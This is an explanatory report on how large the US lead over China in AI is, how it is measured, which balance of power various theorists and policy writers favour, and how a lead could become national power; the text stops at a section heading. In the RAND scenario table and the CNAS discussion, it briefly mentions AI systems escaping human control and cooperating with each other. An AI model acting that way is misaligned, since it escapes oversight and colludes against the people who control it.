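# Is a US Lead over China in Advanced AI Valuable? How the Answer Depends on the Balance of Power One Wants

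## What is a US lead in AI, and how large is it?

A US lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far American AI is ahead of AI in other countries. In practice the comparison is with China, the only other country whose companies build models close to the best. American officials and several AI companies say the United States must keep this lead, though they do not always mean the same thing by it. In the second half of 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The American advantage in the chips used for those models is much larger, perhaps tenfold, but China may well end up ahead in some uses of AI, such as manufacturing.

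A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, that companies use to train models and run them for customers. The leading American models are closed, meaning that customers use them over the internet and the developer keeps the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run or modify the model.

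Other terms describe AI that does not exist yet, or whose arrival people dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every cognitive task. An intelligence explosion would be a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. A lead of a few months matters little while AI improves steadily, but it could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself.

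### Four leads under one name

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay from Astral Codex Ten, divides the competition into compute, models and applications. Applications include both civilian and military uses, which differ enough to treat separately. The US could therefore lead in any of four areas: model capability, compute, adoption across the economy and military use.

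Researchers measure model capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. They measure compute by counting chips and weighting each by its speed. The size of the compute lead depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, cites an analysis of product roadmaps which projects that the Chinese firm Huawei would produce 4% as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures compare only the two companies' output in each year. Nvidia sells to much of the world, Google and Amazon make their own chips, and Chinese developers also use stockpiled and smuggled American chips and rent others abroad.

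Astral Codex Ten puts the ratio of the two countries' total stocks at ten to one. The same essay cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the US would add 31 times as many chips as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as many if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Anthropic cites another study that estimates a ratio of about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its restrictions. These figures are consistent, because a country can hold a tenth of its rival's stock and add a thirtieth as many new chips in the same year, which would increase the ratio of stocks.

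Adoption means how widely firms and public bodies use AI. Surveys of firms, revenue and volume of use each measure part of it. Astral Codex Ten expects China to do best on this front, since it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing and can override objections about lost jobs. Anthropic, which also treats adoption as a separate front, points out that businesses have taken up Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. Wide use also does not guarantee income. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models in a Chinese price war and thinks the industry may make no profit until 2030. Low prices help Chinese firms adopt AI but leave developers with less money for chips.

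There is little public evidence on whether the US or China makes better military use of AI, because armed forces keep most of the relevant information secret. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Such purchases show that an army uses AI, but not how well it does so or whether American forces do better. Government tests of AI models' hacking skill come closer to a measurement, but they cover what a model can do in a laboratory, so they are evidence of model capability rather than military use.

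### Points and months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. One can measure the gap between American and Chinese models on such an index in points, by subtracting the Chinese score from the American score on the same day, or in months, by finding how long ago the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has now.

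For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, a gap of just under 8 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Kimi's score on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. That lag would have grown by a day for every further day without a better Chinese model, even if no American company had released anything.

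Dividing a lead in points by the speed of the frontier converts it directly into months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that speed an 8-point lead equals about seven months. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same lead would equal three and a half months. A lead can therefore shrink in months while it holds steady or even grows in points. A similar pattern appeared in June 2026, when *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the horizontal reading to a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 51 and matched an American model only 3.4 months older, although the best American model at the time scored 60.

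The measured lag also depends on the rule for "caught up". When Epoch AI compares open-weight with closed models, it allows for statistical noise by resampling the benchmark scores many times. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This generous rule gives a lag of four months. If the open model's best estimate must be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

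The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models using a method from school examinations, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions (CAISI, 2026). Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, then rescales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its spring 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about fourteen times as high. The gap in raw percentages varies by test and shrinks when a test is too easy for both models. GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 97% on one set of mathematics problems,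 but they scored 78% and 44% on PortBench, a private test in which the model must rewrite a program in another language.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) repeated the exercise for that model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber capability, the skill of finding and exploiting security flaws. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which involved a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, gives a later result. The table compares these measurements.

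| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese against best US models since 2023, general capability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models, general capability | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models, general capability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
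| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 against US models | About 6 months in general, 4 in cyber |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Several rows compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. This is a reasonable proxy because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight. It may become less reliable, because Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed, according to Anthropic.

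### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates published since October 2026 are further apart than those in the table. That month, Mint reports, Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% lower. The article mentions that Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse. It also estimates that the lag could reach nine months but gives no method, so that figure is best treated as a journalist's guess about the trend.

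A good part of the disagreement comes from who chooses the tests. CAISI notes that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on DeepSeek's own published scores, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which no developer could have trained on. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But when the British and American institutes jointly tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in a browser engine, it gained full control in none of the cases, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

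An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can underrate Chinese models, because testers often reach them through outside hosting companies and poor hosting can lower the scores. CAISI guarded against this by running the models on its own rented servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspects CAISI of a political agenda, which is a fair worry about an American agency that grades Chinese products. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it knew the results, and when Britain's AISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, its results were close to CAISI's.

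All these measurements start from release dates, but companies do not release everything they have. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which finished training in January 2026 and was in use inside the company in February, but reached outside partners only in April because of its hacking ability. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and claimed a slightly higher score than Mythos on one cyber benchmark. That suggests a lag of four months from Mythos's release to partners, or seven from the end of its training. Z.ai's claim was not independently checked, and the company itself reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a harder test, against 78.0% for Mythos. Chinese companies hold models back too. Noahpinion supposes that they wait less because they are followers and have fewer security worries, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot verify it.

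Chinese developers may have kept pace partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused them of deliberately and aggressively distilling American models, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports. Several Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. If the accusation is right, the measured lag reflects how fast Chinese developers can copy, and it could widen if American companies learned to prevent copying. Distillation might also leave a model weaker in some areas than others, since it can copy only the abilities that show in the stronger model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*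 gives distillation as a possible reason for Kimi's weakness in cyberattacks.

Sources disagree even more about whether the lead is growing or shrinking. AISI found a lag in cyber abilities of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its count the gap has narrowed, though it warns against applying this finding to other abilities or to the most recent American models. The Decoder notes that in May 2026, CAISI's data indicated a widening gap and Artificial Analysis's data a steady one. The Korea Times cites Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, among others, for the view that China appeared to be erasing the American lead in 2026. Part of the disagreement arises because single releases can change the rankings quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, although the model had not become any worse. An average over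 many months, such as Epoch's estimate of a seven-month lag, is a safer guide than a ranking from the week of a launch.

### From ten times the chips to one or two years

Astral Codex Ten proposes that having ten times as much compute gives a country a lead of one to two years in AI models, or half a generation to a full generation, where a generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The essay gives no derivation, but one can calculate how fast compute must grow for this to hold. If the compute behind the best models grows by a factor of g each year, a country with R times as much compute as its rival reaches any given level log R / log g years earlier. With R = 10, a one-year lead requires compute to grow tenfold a year, and a two-year lead requires it to grow about 3.2-fold.

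At the same growth rates, a 31-fold advantage would amount to a lead of one and a half to three years, and a twofold advantage to only about four to seven months. The relation is logarithmic, so each time a rival doubles its chips, the lead shrinks by the same number of months, whether the advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold or from twofold to parity.

Astral Codex Ten explicitly assumes that a model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it, and that better methods do not favour either country for long because each side soon learns or steals what the other has found. Its estimate also relies on unstated assumptions. One is that both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest training runs. If American companies divide theirs among several competitors and millions of customers while China concentrates its own, the largest American run will use less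 than ten times the compute of the largest Chinese run. The others are that growth continues at its recent pace and that the chip count includes chips Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Converting the ratio of chips into time predicts a model lead of 12 to 24 months, but most measurements find four to eight. Faster growth in compute cannot explain the whole difference, because compute would have to grow about fiftyfold a year for a tenfold advantage to give a lead of only seven months. Copying and uncounted chips probably explain much of it. Anthropic similarly thinks that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities if it stopped distillation and closed the gaps in its export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers these measures would hold back, so its estimate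 deserves some caution, but it matches the range predicted from the ratio of chips.

### How the lead became an aim of US policy

Export controls came before any declared race. Anthropic credits the last three administrations, of both parties, with restricting China's access to advanced chips. In November 2024, the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of relations with China, recommended that Congress establish and fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The programme would have given the government authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

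The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, made American dominance in AI an explicit goal. It proposed to remove regulation, speed up the building of data centres and power supply, and sell American chips and models to allied countries as a package. It did not adopt the Commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project. The Commission had asked for a lead in models, specifically in the race to AGI, but the Action Plan also sought a lead in adoption and in world markets, where price may matter more than being a few months ahead on a benchmark.

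## What is a balance of power, and which balance do people want?

The American dominance that the Action Plan called for is one of several ways power could be spread among states. A balance of power is a distribution in which no state can dominate the other major states. Under primacy, one state, here the United States, is clearly stronger than every rival. Scholars of international relations also call a world with one great power unipolar, a world with two bipolar, and a world with more than two multipolar. They have argued for decades about which of these is the most peaceful, and people who debate AI policy often rely on one of their answers without naming it.

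### Balancing against the strongest

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded structural realism, argues that states must look after their own security because no authority stands above them and today's friend may become tomorrow's enemy. If one state becomes much stronger than the rest, the others worry about what it will do later, even if it behaves with restraint now. They build up their own strength or form alliances until power is roughly even again. His examples in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (Waltz, 2000) are the European reactions to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. He considers unipolarity the least durable arrangement, partly because other states react this way and partly because dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad.

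Waltz also thinks that competition between two great powers is simpler than competition among several. Two powers mainly have to watch each other. When there are several, each depends on allies as well as on its own efforts, and has to estimate the strength of every other state and guess which coalitions will hold. His example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union constrained each other for over four decades and never fought a war directly. But that is only one case, and nuclear weapons may explain the peace better than the number of great powers does.

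Two countries can be in balance in this sense even if their forces are unequal. Waltz counts them as having nuclear parity once each could strike back after an attack, whatever the size of their arsenals. When he wrote, China had five to seven missiles that could reach almost any American target and about a dozen more that could reach the west coast. He doubted that the United States would attack those missiles, because it could lose several cities if it had miscounted them or failed to destroy them all.

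The main objection to Waltz is that threatened states often do not balance. The historian Paul Schroeder found that European states had frequently tried to stay uninvolved or joined the stronger side. Waltz concedes that his theory can predict that a balance will return but not when, which makes it hard to refute. In 2000 he named Europe, China, Japan and, in the more distant future, Russia as candidates to restore the balance. Only China has since come close, and it did so mostly through economic growth, which it would have wanted whether or not it feared the United States.

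### Peace under one dominant state

Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that order depends on a dominant state. This state sets the rules, protects trade and provides security, and other states mostly comply because they know it would win a war. Over time, its costs rise and other economies grow faster, until the rules no longer match the distribution of power. Gilpin thought a great war had usually resolved this mismatch. Supporters of this view, known as hegemonic stability theory, cite the century of relative peace under British leadership after 1815. Critics reply that Britain dominated the seas and world finance but never the European continent, where several great powers balanced one another, so Waltz's supporters can attribute much of the same peace to a balance of power.

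Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, applied a similar argument to the United States and concluded that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. If the leading state is so far ahead that no coalition could match it, no other state competes for first place, and the states below it have less reason to arm against each other. Geography also makes a coalition against the United States less likely, because two oceans separate it from the other great powers, while earlier coalitions had formed against powers in the middle of a continent. The supporting case is the 1990s, when, as Brooks and Wohlforth recount, the Soviet Union collapsed, Japan stagnated and the American economy grew vigorously. Waltz agrees in part, accepting that American leadership suppressed balancing among the states of Western Europe.

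The political scientist Nuno Monteiro objects that a dominant state still fights weaker states that defy it, as the United States did in Iraq, Serbia and Afghanistan. His article *Unrest Assured* (2011/12) also finds that scholars use "stability" in different senses. Some mean that an arrangement lasts, others that it is peaceful, and Wohlforth means both, so Monteiro avoids the word. The difference matters for AI because a country could use advanced AI to make its dominance very durable without making the world peaceful.

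### The danger of catching up

A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958), which described the world as a pyramid with a dominant state at the top. Countries industrialise at different times, so a large country that starts late can catch up quickly. Organski expected war when such a challenger came close to parity and was dissatisfied with the existing order. A challenger that is far behind knows it would lose a war, but once the gap is small, both sides may expect to win. *The War Ledger* (1980), by Organski and Jacek Kugler, tested the theory and found that the major wars between leading contenders had come when one was overtaking the other, although about half of the overtakings it counted happened without war.

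Defenders of the theory point to Germany's rise against Britain before 1914. The best-known counterexample is the United States, which overtook Britain at about the same time without a war. Organski's followers answer that the Americans were broadly satisfied with the order Britain led. This is plausible, but satisfaction is hard to measure in advance, and inferring it from the absence of war makes the theory impossible to disprove.

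### One lead, opposite verdicts

These theories disagree about whether parity is safe. Suppose that the American lead over China in military use of AI shrinks from two years to two months, and that the overall balance of power between the two countries shifts with it. A follower of Waltz would expect two well-matched rivals to restrain each other. A follower of Organski would think the most dangerous period was approaching, particularly if China still resented the American-led order. A follower of Wohlforth would worry that the United States could no longer keep the peace. If the lead instead grew to five years, the follower of Waltz would expect other countries to resist, while the other two would feel safer.

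Historical evidence has not settled the disagreement, because each school can explain the same events. Waltz attributes the peace of the Cold War to the balance between two great powers, but power transition theorists can credit American superiority, since the Soviet economy was always much smaller than the American one. The First World War fits both Waltz's account of uncertain alliances among several powers and Organski's account of Germany catching up with Britain.

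AI also weakens an assumption behind Waltz's case for two powers, which is that each can judge the other's strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Published estimates of China's lag support this, since they vary widely with the choice of tests. But Sarah Kreps argues in a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable.

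Balancing may also be too slow, because states need years to build weapons and negotiate alliances. An intelligence explosion might give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough to impose its will on all others, before anyone could respond. The balance would then not return, even if Waltz is right about how states react to a dominant power. This depends on whether a country could turn AI into power that quickly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country that built it would still have to put it to use.

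In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world bipolar for now, but he reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips and China had 15%. This looks something like the Cold War if one counts the powers, but like American primacy with one serious challenger if one compares their shares.

### Eight worlds after AGI

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight ways AGI could redistribute power. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. In the first four scenarios below, several actors develop AGI in a close race, and in the last four a single actor leads.

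| Scenario | What happens | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries build AGI, but the US and its allies adopt it faster and restrict rivals' access to chips | The US and its allies |
| Cold War 2 | The US and China develop roughly equivalent AGI | China, relative to the US |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI becomes cheap and spreads to many states, companies and other groups | Many smaller actors |
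| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, which both powers secretly evade | No one, since AGI is largely held back |
| The New '90s | US companies and the government build AGI more than a year before anyone else | The US |
| Authoritarian Advantage | AGI suits centralised rule, and China spreads its systems abroad | China |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems escape human control and cooperate with each other | The AI systems |
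| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears falling behind for good and resorts to force, perhaps over Taiwan | No one, since conflict halts development |

The RAND team chose these scenarios for the size of their effects and does not claim that they are likely. The list therefore shows only which distributions of power informed people think are possible.

The RAND team classes Cold War 2 as an outcome that empowers America's adversaries, even though the United States keeps rough economic and military parity. It does so because it compares each country's power after AGI with its power before, and in this scenario the United States loses its clear edge. Someone who wants a balance of power might count the same distribution as a success, although tension over Taiwan persists in this scenario and the two governments hardly cooperate on safety. The team also considered an outcome in which both powers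 gain at the expense of the rest of the world, but treated it as a variant of the others because one side usually gains more.

None of the eight scenarios has the two countries building or governing AGI together. The Corked Bottle comes closest, but it relies on a treaty that mainly holds AGI back and that neither side really trusts. In the interviews, the team presented a more hopeful possibility, the New Renaissance, in which development continues under strict controls and science flourishes, but no scenario of that name is among the final eight.

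### Four aims

Lasting primacy is the aim closest to official American policy. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump insists the United States leads China and all others "and will continue to do so". They also quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 called for actions that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Others would prefer a coalition of democracies to lead. Pavel and colleagues say many policymakers and technologists hope for their first scenario, in which such a coalition pulls ahead.

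Some supporters of primacy value American strength for its own sake, while others value liberal government and want the leading power to be a democracy. Both groups predict that the lead can last and that other countries will either accept it or fail to overturn it. Those who value liberal government must also predict that the United States would stay liberal and use its power with restraint. Waltz was sceptical about the restraint, observing that the United States had shown little of it in Central America over the previous century, where no other power stood in its way.

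A temporary lead is a different aim, though it requires many of the same policies at first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to spend extra time on safety. It could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related proposal the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. His proposal falls between the first two aims, because the coalition might share the benefits of AI while keeping control of it.

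People who hold this aim value safety and liberal government, and regard superiority as a means to both. They have to predict that the leader will later give up some of its advantage and that the rival will accept the terms. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war to stop it from becoming stronger. A similar offer failed in 1946, when the United States, which alone had the atomic bomb, proposed under the Baruch Plan to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, in part because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

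Few American writers openly ask for a lasting balance between the United States and China, but several propose something close to it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) gives priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI and keeping as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to winning or slowing the race. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a global security architecture that keeps enough stability among competing actors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would have each power deter the other's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. CNAS wants Washington to manage rivalry and coordination together, but it also advises preparing to steal AGI if China gets it first, so it hardly favours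 equality.

People can want a balance of power as a means of preventing war, but that reason holds only if Waltz is right that it does. They can also want one because they value pluralism, a world in which no single government decides for everyone, or the sovereignty of states that do not want to live under another's rules. Waltz gives a reason that appeals to both kinds of supporter: "Concentrated power invites distrust because it is so easily misused." But a balance between two countries protects their own sovereignty far better than anyone else's. Segal notes that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to develop their own strengths and help create a multipolar AI world. For them, a lasting American-Chinese balance might only mean depending on two powers instead of one.

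Joint or international control would take the most advanced AI out of national competition. Rendall and colleagues survey the proposals, which range from regulation by an international agency to an international monopoly on advanced AI research. Others would have states agree on limits to AI development, as the philosopher William MacAskill does in his plan for a global convention. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail.

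Supporters of joint control usually value peace and human survival above any country's advantage, and are willing to give up some national sovereignty for them. They predict that states could agree, verify each other's compliance, and keep the controlling body from abusing its position. Waltz, however, argued that powerful states create international institutions and keep them only as long as they serve those states' interests. If he is right, joint control would probably need a balance of power between its main members, since a country strong enough to ignore the institution would have little reason to obey it.

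All four aims treat states as the holders of power, although private companies build the most capable American models. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He therefore also wants a balance between the companies and the state. An American lead could leave a few companies, or a president, with few checks on their power. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. For anyone who supports primacy for the sake of liberal government, this is as serious a worry as a Chinese victory.

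People can agree on every prediction and still choose different aims. Suppose, to use invented figures, that American primacy carried a 6% risk of great-power war over thirty years and a lasting balance carried 10%. Someone who cared only about peace would choose primacy, but someone who thought it wrong for one government to have power over all others might accept the extra four percentage points of risk to have a balance. If the figures were reversed, as Waltz might expect, both would choose the balance. Better evidence about the causes of war could therefore change the first person's aim, but it would have to show a much larger difference in risk to change the second's.

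## How could a lead in AI become power over a rival?

A better AI model gives a government power over another state only once someone turns it into something that state needs or fears, such as a much larger economy or weapons it cannot stop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the boldest account of how this could happen the "dominance doctrine". In this account, AI systems take over AI research, and the leading country's models improve so fast that nobody can catch up. Those models then design weapons and defences that no other country can match, which gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage and lets it stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that this idea became popular in American policy circles along with the beliefs that AGI was close and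 would arrive suddenly.

CNAS is more cautious about the step from technology to power. AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might not always do so. CNAS describes five ways AGI could shift the balance between the two countries. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give one country more influence over the world's information, supply new military capabilities, escape human control on a large scale, or have later political effects. Loss of control would probably hurt the leader as well as its rival, and political upheaval might too.

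CNAS also distinguishes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. A lead is worth most while only one country has AGI, and that phase lasts about as long as the lead. If China reached AGI six months after the United States, Washington would have six months to use it against a rival without it. CNAS warns that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. A government might then not know that it alone had AGI.

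### How AI research by AI could widen a gap

Suppose that American companies' AI models are six months ahead of China's, and that AI makes AI research ten times as fast once it reaches a certain level of skill. The Americans reach that level on 1 January and the Chinese on 1 July. During those six months the Americans make as much progress as they would in 60 months at today's pace, so their lead grows from six months of progress to five years.

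Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the gap in progress to keep growing after that. In this example, it stops growing on 1 July if Chinese research also becomes ten times as fast, because both sides then progress at the same speed, with Chinese companies still six months behind. The gap would keep growing if every improvement sped up research further, even if China stayed six months behind. China would fall further behind in time only if it progressed more slowly than the Americans had at the same level, perhaps because it had fewer chips. At four times today's speed, China would need 15 months to make the progress the Americans made in six, and its lag would grow from six months to 15.

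A tenfold speedup is also a high estimate. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) cites an estimate by Eth and Davidson that automating AI research would speed up progress in AI software three to six times. At those speeds, a six-month lead would become 18 months to three years of progress.

The speed-up may be smaller because researchers must test their ideas on chips, and an AI that thinks faster does not make an experiment finish sooner. Suppose that a quarter of the time research takes today goes into experiments that nobody can shorten. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.25 + 0.75/10), or about three. Even if everything else took no time, the speed-up could not exceed four. New chips would ease this limit only slowly, since a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, according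 to Sytsma. Chip shortages limit both countries, but they limit the one with fewer chips more. Research may also bring diminishing returns, since both people and AI systems tend to make the easier discoveries first.

Copying could reduce the gap further. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal the weights of an American automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion, which might go faster if China took fewer precautions. Distillation would probably help a rival less at this stage, because a company that used its best model only for its own research would give outsiders few outputs to copy. The rival would need spies or hackers instead.

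The table shows how each of these limits would change the example.

| Assumption | American lead on 1 July, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|
| Research runs ten times as fast for all six months | 60 |
| The speed-up halves every two months, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 | 35 |
| A quarter of research time cannot be shortened | About 18 |
| Research runs ten times as fast, but China steals models that are one month old | 10 |
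| A quarter of research time cannot be shortened, and China steals models that are one month old | About 3 |

In the last case, automated research leaves China closer to the US than it was at the start. Computer security could therefore affect the size of the lead as much as the speed of research does.

There is little evidence yet of a lead in AI that rivals cannot close. Amadori and colleagues cite an investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Late in 2026, Chinese models were only months behind. Supporters of the doctrine can answer that AI was not yet doing most AI research.

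Sytsma examines what might happen over a longer period. His model follows two economies and measures the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, x, and in how widely it uses AI, z. When computing hardware is plentiful, the advantages change as follows, apart from the initial head start:

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λ means that an advantage fades on its own as the follower imitates the leader. β measures the improvement in models that comes from wider use, for example through more data, and ρ measures the increase in use that comes from better models. If both λ values are negative, the lead disappears when λₓλ_z is greater than βρ and grows when it is smaller. If both advantages fade at a rate of 0.25 a year and feedback is weak, at 0.05 and 0.1, then λₓλ_z is 0.0625 and βρ is 0.005, so the lead disappears. If they fade at 0.2 a year and feedback is very strong,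 at 0.9 in both directions, then λₓλ_z is 0.04 and βρ is 0.81, so the lead grows even though AI is not improving itself.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three to 24 months. In about half of them, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years. That share depends on the range of values Sytsma chose for λₓ, so it is not a forecast of how likely such dominance is. He drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which meant that a lead in AI quality reinforced itself in about five runs out of eight, and those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that people can keep it under control.

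The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs whether the leader began three months or 24 months ahead, although longer head starts produced more extreme gaps. If the model is roughly right, strong feedback matters more than a few extra months of head start. The hundredfold gaps that involved self-improving AI took about ten years to appear on average, which would give a rival time to respond.

### A larger economy and more influence

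Aschenbrenner expects that once AI can also do physical work, through robots, the leading economy could grow by tens of percent a year and become far larger than the others within a decade. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30% a year with AGI while the other grows by 3% without it. After ten years the first is about ten times as large. But if the second country gets AGI after six months and then grows just as fast, the first stays only about 12% larger. A short lead produces economic dominance only if something keeps the follower from growing as fast, such as a lasting shortage of chips or robots.

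Wealth also gives a country less power over a nuclear state than over other countries. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, points out in Perry World House's 2025 volume on the AGI race that North Korea has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* makes a similar point about Russia, which can resist American pressure although the United States is 15 times as wealthy. A richer country could still offer allies better terms, pay for a larger army and make its sanctions more painful, but these forms of power would not let it dictate to a nuclear rival.

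Influence over information is harder to assess. Fearon expects AGI to help governments, groups and individuals run propaganda campaigns, but he thinks these will probably increase distrust and division. He finds it fanciful that AI could quickly persuade large majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted. On his view, a lead might help one country weaken another's politics without winning its people over. The leading country's own politics could suffer too, so CNAS recommends American programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

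### Cyberattacks and the Gulf War comparison

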